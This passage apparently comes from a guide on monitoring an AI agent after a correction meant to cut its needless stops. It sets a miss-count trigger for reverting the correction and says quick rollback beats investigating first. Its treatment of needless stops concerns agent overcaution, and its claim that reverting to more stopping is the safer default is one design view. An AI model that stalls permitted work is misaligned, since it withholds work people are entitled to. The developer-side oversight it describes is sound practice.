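The number of confirmed misses is a second criterion. If the test results imply that users and reviewers will find about five a month, chance alone will produce ten or more in only about 3% of months, so ten is a reasonable trigger. For the most serious hazards, one miss should be enough. The developer can replay the incident with the old agent and, if it stops on strong evidence that the new one ignored, immediately restore the old behavior for that type of hazard. They should also reverse a correction that hasn't reduced needless stops in real use, since it adds risk for no benefit.

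Reversing the correction is useful only if it is quick. The developer can undo a constant, a threshold or a sentence in the prompt by changing one setting, but needs to have kept the old weights to undo a final training stage. Reversing first and investigating afterwards is safer, because a few days of needless stops usually do less damage than a few days of missed hazards.
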